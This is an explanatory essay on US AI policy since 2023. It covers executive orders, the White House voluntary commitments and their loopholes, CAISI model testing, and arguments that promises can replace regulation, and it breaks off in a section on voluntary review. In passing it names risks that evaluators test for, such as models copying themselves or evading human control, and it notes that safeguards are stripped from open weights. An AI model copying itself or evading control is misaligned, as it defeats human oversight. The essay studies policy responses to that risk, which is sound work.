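# Industry responses to US AI policy, and whether voluntary commitments can replace regulation

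## How the US government can bind an AI company, and what it has asked for since 2023

No federal statute in the United States requires developers to test their most capable AI models for dangers before releasing them. Since 2023 the government has relied mainly on voluntary commitments, which are public promises that companies make to a government. No statute requires these promises, and breaking one carries no penalty of its own. Seven companies made the first set at the White House in July 2023. Six companies signed the latest, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. Between those dates, Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump issued several executive orders on AI, which companies mostly praised.

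The promises mostly cover frontier models, AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Officials worry that such a model could help someone attack computer networks or make a biological or chemical weapon, and the developer sees the model before anyone else does. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, describes a federal approach that has relied largely on voluntary testing, partnerships with industry and powers that agencies already held. The report leaves Congress to decide whether to keep that approach or require tests before release.

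### From statute to promise

Congress's strongest instrument is the statute. A statute can create a duty, name an enforcer and set a penalty, and the duty lasts until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down. So far Congress has only bills and drafts for frontier models. One of them, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, would require developers to evaluate certain models before deployment. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) mentions another, the FRONTIER Act, which covers internal risk management, corporate governance and third-party evaluation. State legislatures have moved faster, and their statutes already bind the companies they cover. Several states require transparency plans and reports of critical incidents, and Illinois requires safety audits.

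Federal agencies can also bind companies by issuing rules. Congress often writes a statute in broad terms and leaves a department or commission to fill in the detail. The agency typically publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and issues a final version, which companies must obey much as they would the statute. The rule cannot exceed the authority Congress gave the agency.

An executive order is a presidential instruction to federal agencies. The president has authority over the officials who run those agencies but not over private firms, so an order can bind companies only through powers that a statute already grants. Orders are attractive because a president can sign one in an afternoon, though a successor can cancel it just as quickly.

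Contracts and testing agreements bind only the companies that choose to sign them, so the government's leverage comes from what a company wants from it. According to the 2026 White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump signed an order in July 2025 to keep federal agencies from using AI models with ideological biases. Only developers that sold, or hoped to sell, to the government had a reason to adapt. Under a testing agreement, a developer gives government evaluators access to a model on agreed terms. The Congressional Research Service notes that the early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests, and that some frontier developers had no agreement at all.

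Voluntary commitments rank last in legal force, because a company can drop one without breaking any law written to enforce it. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, observed in *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* that the 2023 commitments contained no explicit rules and were mostly about the future. Still, a vague statute that nobody enforces may well change less than a promise made by a company that fears something worse.

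### Why Biden needed a Cold War statute

Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 relied on a law passed by Congress to require reports from AI companies. Biden wanted the government to know who was training very large models and what their safety tests had found. He could direct the Secretary of Commerce to collect this information, but he needed authority from Congress to make companies such as OpenAI or Google provide it. Section 4.2 therefore invoked the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, describes as a Cold War-era law that gives the president powers to ensure the nation's defence. The order gave the Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports (Federal Register, 2023).

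The duty was to fall on any company that was developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "potential dual-use foundation model", roughly a large general-purpose model with dangerous as well as ordinary uses. The company would have to report:

- its current and planned training work, and how it protected that work from attack;
- who held the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model; whoever has them can run it) and how the company guarded them;
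- the results of red-teaming, which means testing a model by trying to make it fail or do harm, and what the company had done about them.

NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, was to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies would have to describe any red-teaming they had done on whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain, could find and exploit software flaws, could be used to influence events, or might copy itself.

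Biden's drafters used computing power to decide which models the duty covered, pending a better definition from Commerce. It applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Anyone with a cluster of machines in a single data centre, joined by fast enough links and capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, would also have to report its existence, location and total computing power. Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster of exactly that size would reach the general model threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about eleven and a half days.

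All of this was a duty to report. Nothing in section 4.2 let an official delay a model or forbid one.

In the same order, Biden told NIST to write guidelines on safe development "with the aim of promoting consensus industry standards", but he invoked no power to make companies follow them. For cloud providers, the firms that rent out computing power, he used a second statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and told Commerce to propose regulations requiring them to report foreign customers training large models. Whether a company could safely ignore a part of the order depended on whether Congress had already granted the power to enforce it.

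The reporting duty was also easy to undo, because Trump could revoke Executive Order 14110 without a vote in Congress. He did so through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to a note in the U.S. Code. Executive Order 14110 had been in force for less than fifteen months.

### The office that tests the models

One institution from the Biden years survived under new names. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with their developers. It was called the AI Safety Institute until Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name on 3 June 2025. In the autumn of 2026 it officially became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump now wants agencies to call AI "super intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation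 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats most of the 2025 mandate nearly word for word: voluntary agreements with developers, help with voluntary standards, and unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

CAISI has considerable access to models. By the time it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see what a model can do without them, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. But CAISI lacks authority, because nobody in the federal government or at the frontier companies has a legal duty to listen to it, as the AI policy publication Transformer points out in *Making CAISI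 the AI agency we need*.

CAISI is also small. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026). Representative Jay Obernolte has a bill that would establish the centre in law and give it $20 million a year, though he told a hearing that it probably needed closer to $100 million, as FedScoop reported in *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The administration hired and fired one director within days in April 2026. The next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

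CAISI's independence is also in some doubt. Transformer reported that the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments in June. In November, the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. That claim rests on two unnamed former officials, but it fits an October Reuters report carried by CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, about a plan to move three of the centre's senior people.

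### The federal steps since 2023

In the table below, a step is "binding" if it imposed a legal duty on AI companies directly or told an agency to impose one under a named statute.

| Date | Step | Binding on companies? |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies make the first voluntary commitments to the Biden White House | No |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | Yes, in part: reports under the Defense Production Act |
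| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | No; it ends the basis for those reports |
| July 2025 | Trump releases his AI Action Plan | No |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws | No; its targets are the states |
| 20 March 2026 | The White House publishes a legislative framework | No; it is advice to Congress |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs an order on frontier models and cybersecurity | No; developers may take part |
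| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the Accord | No |
| 3 December 2026 | The signatories agree to milestones for 31 December and 31 January | No |

The White House planned to go beyond the voluntary commitments that companies made in July 2023. Its fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, said that it was also developing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation. The order came three months later, but Congress did not pass the legislation. Eight more companies made the commitments in September 2023 and Apple did in 2024, bringing the total to 16.

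Trump's executive order of December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), targeted state AI laws and did not itself regulate the industry. Trump told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. He wanted federal law to displace (pre-empt) state law, but he could not achieve that across the board by executive order, and he asked his advisers to draft a recommendation for Congress. In the meantime, developers still had to obey the state laws that applied to them, as the legal news site Mondaq advised its readers. The order came closest to regulating companies directly where Trump told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on a federal disclosure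 standard for AI models, which would be an agency rule if the commission adopted it and had the power to do so.

The White House's *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) consists of legislative recommendations, many of which begin with "Congress should". One is that national security agencies should acquire the technical skill to understand frontier models, partly by consulting the developers. Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026) call the recommendations nonbinding in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a client alert from the law firm Holland & Knight.

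Trump's June 2026 order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave tasks only to agencies. One was to design a voluntary framework for showing the government certain models early, and Trump added that nothing in that section authorised mandatory licensing. The Accord has no legal weight, according to Maggie Eastland's Bloomberg article *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, although Trump told reporters it was "morally binding". The Accord's deadlines have no legal force either. The six companies are to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

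The government could still compel AI companies to act. In 2026 the administration used export controls, which rest on statutes much older than the current debate about AI, to make Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. But only one of the nine steps in the table created a general duty for AI developers, and Trump cancelled it.

Companies still praised much of this programme, but their praise may not show that a policy constrains them. A company may welcome an order because it thinks the demands are wise or because the order demands nothing of it, and its press release could read the same either way. A law applies even to a company that would rather not comply, including when a rival is about to release something better, and voluntary commitments could replace law only if companies kept them under the same pressure.

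## What AI companies promised the White House in 2023

The Biden White House and seven AI companies settled the first of the 2023 commitments in about eleven weeks. Anne Neuberger, the White House's chief cyber adviser, had already met executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies in April to discuss security risks and had urged them to consider watermarking, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*. On 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. She said afterwards that companies had an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" to make their products safe, according to *White House Announces Initiatives to Promote “Responsible” AI Innovation* (2023), a summary of the meeting by the law firm WilmerHale.

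Bruce Reed, one of Biden's deputy chiefs of staff, led the work that followed. The White House told the four companies to come back in a month with ideas for rules for their industry, according to *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*, a Politico profile of Reed from autumn 2023. Reed's office then worked with the companies on a document setting out what they might agree to. Any company could have refused to sign, so Reed could include only what the companies would accept.

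Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the voluntary commitments on 21 July 2023. In a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Tim Fist observed that the seven included most of the developers with the expertise and supercomputers to build a frontier model (Scharre, Depp and Fist, 2023, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*). Seamans noted that some large names were missing, including Apple and Elon Musk's xAI (*Making Sense of Tech Companies’ AI Commitments to the White House*).

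IBM and Nvidia also did not sign in July. They signed on 12 September, along with Adobe, Cohere, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House announced the new signatories in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple signed on 26 July 2024, after launching Apple Intelligence, and xAI never signed.

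### The eight promises

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the July wording of the eight commitments, grouped under safety, security and trust. Some are quite specific, but nearly all contain a phrase that lets the company decide how much to do.

On red-teaming, companies promised to test all major public releases of new models within scope, using their own staff and independent experts. They would give "significant attention" to:

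- help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons;
- help with finding or exploiting software flaws;
- what a model can do with tools, including control of physical systems;
- a model's capacity to copy itself;
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination.

Each company could decide which releases counted as major and how much attention counted as significant. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) pointed out that the companies agreed on no common tests or benchmarks. They also did not promise to act on the results of their tests. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, noted that the companies had left open how test results would affect a release and whether senior managers had to see them. A company could keep its promise to red-team even if it found that its model was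 good at helping hackers and released it anyway.

The companies promised only to "work toward" information sharing. The one definite step they agreed to was establishing or joining a forum for developing shared safety standards. Such a forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information about new capabilities and threats, but this wording doesn't oblige any company to share it. Companies would also engage with governments, civil society and academics "as appropriate". Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI arguably took the definite step five days after the announcement, when they launched the Frontier Model Forum.

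The third promise was to protect the weights of unreleased models. Companies would treat them as "core intellectual property", limit access to staff who needed it for their jobs, and run a programme to detect insider threats. Each company largely set its own standard, because the insider programme had to match the protection the company already gave its most valuable trade secrets. Companies had a financial reason to keep this promise. Fist noted that a frontier model cost tens of millions of dollars to train and had huge commercial value.

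The companies promised much less about weights they chose to publish. According to the accompanying White House fact sheet, they agreed it was vital to release weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered". Paul Scharre called this "a gaping hole", since anyone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards. Meta had released Llama 2 the week before, and Scharre and colleagues reported that an uncensored version of one variant appeared online within a day.

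Companies also promised to encourage outsiders to report flaws by offering bounties, contests or prizes, or by adding AI systems to their existing bug bounty programmes. This is one of the easier promises to check, because whether a bounty programme includes AI systems is a yes-or-no question. But the companies set no minimum reward and no deadline for fixing reported flaws.

The watermarking promise covered audio and images but not text, even though the most powerful models of the time mainly produced text. Companies promised to develop watermarks or provenance data (a record of where a piece of content came from) that would identify the service or model that made the content, and tools to let people check this. They exempted content that people could easily tell from reality, such as the default voice of an AI assistant. They also limited the promise to systems introduced "after the watermarking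 system is developed" and set no date for developing it, so a company could delay its obligation by developing the watermark slowly. Ee and O'Brien acknowledged that text is technically hard to watermark, but could not tell whether that was why the companies had left it out.

Public reporting is the most important promise for anyone who wants to check the others. For each significant new public release within scope, a company would publish the safety evaluations it had conducted, the model's main limitations and effects on societal risks, and the results of adversarial testing. It could withhold findings about dangerous capabilities that would not be "responsible to publicly disclose". This exception is sensible because a detailed account of how a model helps with a weapon could itself help someone build one, but the company alone decides when to use it. The companies did not agree on how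 detailed the reports had to be.

The last two promises are the loosest. Companies "commit generally" to addressing societal risks by empowering their trust and safety teams, advancing safety research and privacy, and protecting children. Almost any spending on these subjects would satisfy this promise. They also agree to help with society's greatest challenges by supporting work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and by backing AI education for students, workers and citizens. An AI company that wants customers in medicine or energy would probably do much of this anyway.

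This vagueness made compliance hard to measure. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found no criteria in the text for deciding whether a company had done enough, so they broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators of their own. One indicator, whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, still requires considerable judgement.

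### Which models the promises covered

In July, the companies limited any promise that mentioned particular models to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". They listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan as examples of that frontier, with DALL-E 2 for image generation. In September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the limit to models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment".

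The change mattered most for companies behind the frontier. Suppose everyone agreed on a measure of overall power, and the industry's best model scored 100 while a trailing company's best scored 60. The table shows which new releases each wording would cover.

| New release | July wording | September wording |
|---|---|---|
| Trailing company's new best model, scoring 80 | Not covered | Covered |
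| Trailing company's cheaper model, scoring 50 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Trailing company's breakthrough, scoring 105 | Covered | Covered |
| Leading company's cheaper model, scoring 90 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Leading company's new best model, scoring 110 | Covered | Covered |

Under the July wording, the trailing company could release the model scoring 80 without red-teaming it or publishing a report. Three commitments would still apply because they did not depend on a model being in scope: information sharing, research on societal risks, and work on society's greatest challenges. These are among the vaguest commitments. If IBM or Salesforce had signed the July text while well behind OpenAI, it would have promised very little about its own next model.

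Neither wording covers the leading company's cheaper model, which scores 90. That model could be far more capable than anything the trailing company has, and a company may well sell more of its cheaper models than of its best one. A test based on a company's own record detects improvement, which is an imperfect measure of danger.

The meaning of "current" is also unclear. If it refers to the day of signing in July, the bar stays at the level of GPT-4, and a trailing company comes within scope once it passes that level, even if its rivals are by then far ahead. If it refers to the day of each release, the bar keeps rising, and a company that was always second could release one powerful model after another without having promised to test any of them. The list of named models supports the first reading. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, seems to have read it this way too, telling clients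 in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* that the promises applied to "the next generation" of models. But the companies did not define how to measure "overall more powerful", so two of them could disagree about whether a model was in scope. Biden's Executive Order 14110 avoided this problem by counting computing operations.

In September the White House widened the scope of the commitments but loosened some of the duties. Companies would now red-team for the listed risks "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and would test and share information in a way consistent with their "contractual obligations". The new introduction also recognised that different companies had different responsibilities. These changes make some sense for September signers such as Scale AI and Palantir, which are not in the same business as OpenAI.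 Wang and colleagues criticised the commitments for asking companies that largely don't develop models to secure model weights. But the changes also gave companies more grounds for deciding that a test did not apply to them. The White House did not specify in the September text whether the first seven signers should follow the new wording or the old.

### A stopgap without a monitor

In both versions, companies intend the commitments to "remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The White House went further in the July preamble, calling them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and in September it called them a bridge to government action. The 2023 commitments were therefore a stopgap by their own terms, and the White House did not present them as a permanent alternative to law.

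The commitments were a stopgap, but they had no end date. Congress passed no law on the same issues, so the condition for ending them at the federal level was never met. Wang and colleagues note that Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 did not cancel them either. By July 2024, the Biden administration was already describing them in more lasting terms. It announced Apple's signature in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) and called the commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation".

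The duration clause also has loopholes. Companies "intend" to keep the promises in effect, which is weaker than promising to. The clause also does not specify whose regulations count, so a company that had to publish safety reports under a state or European law could argue that its promise to the White House on public reporting had lapsed. The text includes no way to settle such a dispute.

Nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their promises. The commitments involved outside experts in testing, but O'Brien and Miller (2023), in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements*, pointed out that the companies had not named anyone to audit the technology or hold them to account. The companies also had no deadline for reporting progress. The White House could not give a timeline when Axios asked about self-reporting and external checks for *White House gets AI firms to take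 safety pledge* (2023). There was no penalty for breaking the commitments either. Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, promised to use "every lever that we have in the federal government" to enforce them, but said in the same interview that legislation was necessary, according to Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023).

The government did have one way to press companies to keep their commitments. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it had previously treated some broken public promises as deceptive. Davis Wright Tremaine warned that companies could face FTC action if they ignored the commitments. Wheeler (2023), in *Supreme Court's Major Questions Doctrine and AI Regulation*, went further, describing the FTC as "charged with enforcing"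 them. That seems too strong, because neither version of the commitments mentions the FTC. The commission would also have trouble proving that a company had broken a promise to advance privacy "generally".

### How people received the deal

Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete" at the July ceremony. The companies mostly presented them as a contribution to future regulation. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* that the commitments would add specific practices to the debate over new laws. Nick Clegg of Meta called the commitments a model for other governments. Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection more modestly called the announcement a "small but positive first step", as quoted in VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards*.

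Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, went further than the White House had asked. He supported licences for the most capable models, a national registry of high-risk systems and "know-your-customer" requirements, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023). Some experts and smaller competitors worried that such rules would favour large companies that could afford to comply.

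Critics objected to both the deal's contents and how the White House had made it. Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, said that the companies wanted to help develop "the test by which they will be graded". Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, suspected that the wording was vague because the companies would accept nothing more specific. She was probably right, given how Reed's office drafted it. Bender wanted the government to regulate the companies rather than compromise with them. Both spoke to Tech Brew for *The problem with Big Tech’s voluntary AI safety commitments* (2023).

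Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said that technology companies had a history of not living up to voluntary pledges. Reed had worked with the group before joining the White House and later returned to lead its AI programme, according to Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI*. So the criticism did not come only from people who distrusted the administration.

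The most damaging criticism was that the companies had promised to do what they were already doing. Bloomberg reported that the commitments formalised and expanded some existing measures, and WilmerHale noted that many AI companies already practised red-teaming. Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told the Daily Caller News Foundation that everything would "continue on essentially as normal".

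White House officials disagreed. One told reporters that the commitments would change the status quo for the companies "in some cases", implying that in other cases they would not. The White House also described them as "pushing the envelope on what companies are doing", according to Good Morning America's *Biden White House, tech companies launch new safeguards around emerging AI technology* (2023). Officials told critics who called the commitments toothless that this was what had been possible in a month.

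Others defended the deal without claiming that it changed much immediately. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had advised the Biden White House on AI, argued that even voluntary efforts teach a company how to organise itself for AI governance. But he also told his Twitter followers that the content was "a bit of a mixed bag", Common Dreams reported. A New York Times column excerpted in OODA Loop's *How Do the White House's A.I. Commitments Stack Up?* argued that getting seven companies, some of them bitter rivals, to agree to anything was a step forward.

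A promise to continue an existing practice can still be useful. A company that tests its models out of habit can stop quietly when money or time runs short, but one that has promised the president to test them will be expected to explain why it stopped. This only helps if people notice that the company has stopped. The White House did not ask the signers to publish what they were already doing in July 2023, so outsiders had no baseline for judging what changed afterwards. For future commitments, Wang and colleagues later proposed that each company publish a report six months after signing, listing what it had done about each promise.

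## The case that voluntary commitments are enough

Most defenders of voluntary commitments think existing law should punish harm done with AI, but that no law should require developers to test a model or get it approved before release. At that stage, they would rely on companies' promises, customers and the threat of lawsuits.

The Trump administration takes roughly this view. The White House fact sheet on the June 2026 order contrasts Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" with a government that should "partner with innovators – not stifle them". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI and crypto adviser until March 2026, has remained influential from outside the White House. IBM and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, each hold a version of this view. ArcaMax reported that the trade group NetChoice welcomed the administration's March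 2026 recommendations to Congress.

These allies differ over how much law they would accept. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* proposes that Congress require disclosure of basic facts about powerful models, such as who built them and what they are for. It also suggests that a federal office test models for dangerous abilities, including helping with weapons and evading human control.

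### Rules go out of date

A rule about AI models has to define which models it covers, using something officials can measure now, such as computing power. If the technology changes before Congress or an agency can rewrite the definition, the rule will cover harmless models or miss dangerous ones. In a16z's podcast episode *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, three of the firm's staff argue that rules on development are hard to define and easy to evade, and that even the meaning of "AI" is unstable. Companies and officials can revise a voluntary commitment much faster than a rule. The White House changed the scope of the 2023 commitments within two months.

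OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who supports licensing, told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that a computing threshold would be the easiest way to decide which models need a licence. But he conceded that the threshold would have to change as algorithms became more efficient, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*.

But Congress could put the duty in a statute and let an agency adjust the threshold. Voluntary commitments go out of date too. The July 2023 text, for example, used GPT-4 and Claude 2 to mark the frontier.

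Christina Montgomery, then IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wrote in *Why a single AI regulator just won't work*, published in The Hill, that a new AI agency would take years to create. Rules about uses also last longer than rules about particular techniques, since a ban on discrimination in lending applies whatever software the bank runs. This is a good reason to keep technical detail out of statutes, but a weaker reason to oppose a short requirement to test models and publish the results, which need not mention any particular technique.

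### Developers know more than officials

A developer employs the people who understand its model best. Sacks made this point in September 2026, after Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower frontier development. "I don't see what you see in the lab," Sacks wrote in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes in full. He said the two should slow down without waiting for Washington's permission if their unreleased models were frightening enough.

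Sacks also argued that self-interest gives companies a reason to act on what they know. In remarks carried by The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*, he said that developers face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a damaging cyberattack, and that customers already punish unpredictable models.

Supporters of voluntary commitments can point to two examples from Anthropic. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company limited the release of its Mythos model because hackers could have misused the model's cyber capabilities. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary,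 quotes the passage.

Even a company that knows about a risk may feel unable to act on it. In 2023, Senator Chuck Schumer said that even well-meaning companies come under "huge pressure" to drop protections their competitors lack, FedScoop reported. Liability may not be enough either, because a company can't pay more in damages than it is worth. Officials also know some things that developers don't, including classified information about who might misuse a model.

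Sacks had already answered the point about competition. He said Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier, so they could agree not to build superintelligence. In the same post, he told them to stop pretending that they needed antitrust law suspended. But an agreement between two dominant companies to withhold a product is the sort of deal that worries antitrust lawyers. If each company instead slows down alone, the problem Schumer raised returns.

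### Delay helps China

Sacks told CBS News that if American companies paused all development, China would "race ahead", according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. The full argument needs four premises:

- binding rules would slow American developers;
- the delay would be long enough to threaten their lead;
- China would not slow down too;
- losing the lead would be worse than the harm the rules prevent.

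Sacks mostly defends the first three. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him pointing out that federal regulators can take years to approve new drugs and aircraft, and concluding that China would win if AI had a similar system.

A short review would not cause that kind of delay. An early draft of the June 2026 order gave the government up to 90 days with a model before release, and the final version cut the limit to 30. Sacks called the change a "game changer" because companies could now take part "without delaying new model releases", according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). If he is right, a compulsory review of the same length need not delay releases either, so the argument is an objection to slow reviews, whether voluntary or compulsory.

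A defender could answer that government deadlines slip, especially at an office as small as CAISI. When a voluntary review runs late, the company can release its model anyway. This protects the American lead, but it also means the review can't stop a dangerous release.

### Existing law already covers most uses

Supporters of this argument think that AI does harm mainly when someone uses it on other people, and that regulators who know the field already oversee most such uses. Krishna gave banking as his main example in Fox Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*. He said banking regulators regulated what banks did with AI, in payments or customer service, rather than treating it as a different technology, and that the same applied in health care and telecoms.

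In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025), Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, compares a model to a hammer: the law punishes a person who hurts someone with a hammer but has no special regime for making them. The administration's March 2026 recommendations would also rely on existing agencies for oversight, according to DHInsights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026).

Two senators challenged this reasoning at the 2023 hearing. Chris Coons said existing regulators were short of resources and lacked many of the powers they needed. Mazie Hirono doubted that Congress could regulate AI by use when the same tool could write a joke or help with election fraud. Her objection is stronger for frontier models. Someone who uses one to attack a water system has no regulator overseeing them, as a bank or hospital does, and usually faces prosecution only after the damage is done.

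Perault accepts that prosecutors may need more training and money. Montgomery proposed a federal centre of AI expertise that would advise every agency but have no regulatory role. These ideas would help with fraud and discrimination. For catastrophic risks, a16z turns to federal testing of the models themselves, which suggests that regulating how models are used is not enough to address those risks.

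### IBM's "precision regulation"

IBM made a similar argument in January 2020, just before the World Economic Forum in Davos. Fortune (2020) reported that the company hoped for rules that might be stricter than industry alone would write but looser than governments might impose. IBM's *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* proposed duties that grow with the risk of each use. Companies would appoint a lead AI ethics official, assess risks, tell consumers about the AI, explain important decisions and test for bias. Governments would encourage voluntary standards, perhaps by giving companies that met them some protection from liability. But IBM also wanted government to act, writing that it was "past time to move from principles to policy".

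In her May 2023 Senate testimony, Christina Montgomery compared AI to a wrench, which can help assemble a desk or an airplane (*Testimony of Christina Montgomery*, 2023). The rules for those products depend on their use and have little to do with the wrench. She asked Congress to require impact assessments for high-risk uses and to make developers disclose technical information about their models and training data.

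When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the country needed an agency to regulate AI, IBM's Christina Montgomery said she didn't think so. But when he asked whether companies should need a licence to produce AI tools, she said "some of them potentially, yes", a less firm answer than IBM's later reputation might suggest. In her written answers the next month, *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* (Montgomery, 2023), she called for federal law to pre-empt similar state laws and for agencies, not private lawsuits, to enforce the rules.

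Krishna was less open to licensing in his own commentary, writing that "we should not create a licensing regime for AI" and arguing that it would raise costs, hurt small and open-source developers and entrench a few large companies. He pointed out that governments had never licensed the invention of new computer chips, only regulated when, where and how people used them. In *Testimony of David Cox* (Cox, 2025), IBM made a similar case to a Senate subcommittee on finance, arguing that a model that summarises company filings should face different rules from one that trades on its own.

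By October 2025 Krishna regretted that an attempt to block state AI laws had failed. He said existing laws on fraud and consumer protection could stop misuse, according to Axios' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI policy* (2025).

In his Fox Business interview, which PYMNTS dates to 5 May 2026, Krishna accepted a new kind of oversight, the government's examination of frontier models for national security risks. He said this would serve everybody well if officials made their judgments "within a few days or a few weeks", but that a "bloated bureaucracy" would hurt America's chances in the AI race. Such a review goes beyond precision regulation because it examines the model itself before most customers have used it. Krishna did not say whether a company should be free to refuse a review. A month later he applauded the June order, which made participation voluntary.

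IBM's policy suits its business. The company sells AI mainly to other businesses and backs open models, which outsiders can inspect and adapt. *Open Source, After Mythos* (Thomas, 2026), by IBM's software chief, argues that open models shift value towards reliability, implementation and industry expertise. According to theCUBE Research, Krishna told analysts that models must become interchangeable, with value moving to the platforms that manage them. IBM sells such platforms. Requiring licences for models could burden the open developers IBM supports and protect OpenAI and Anthropic, while rules on how AI is used would create demand for compliance software. A post on IBM's community site suggested using watsonx.governance, an IBM product, to manage the issues in Montgomery's testimony.

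IBM could still be right. A company with many customers in regulated industries may know a lot about how regulating the uses of AI works in practice, and frontier developers have commercial interests too. Krishna also wanted AI makers to be liable for harm, which would expose IBM to lawsuits. In the 2023 interview *IBM CEO: Washington should hold tech firms accountable for AI*, he said that risk was limited, partly because IBM builds mostly for other companies.

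### A voluntary review can become a licence

In May 2026 Sacks told Trump that the planned voluntary review of AI models would work as a de facto licence and slow releases, according to a Politico report cited by Kahn. He also worried that a future administration could easily make the review mandatory. Trump postponed the order.

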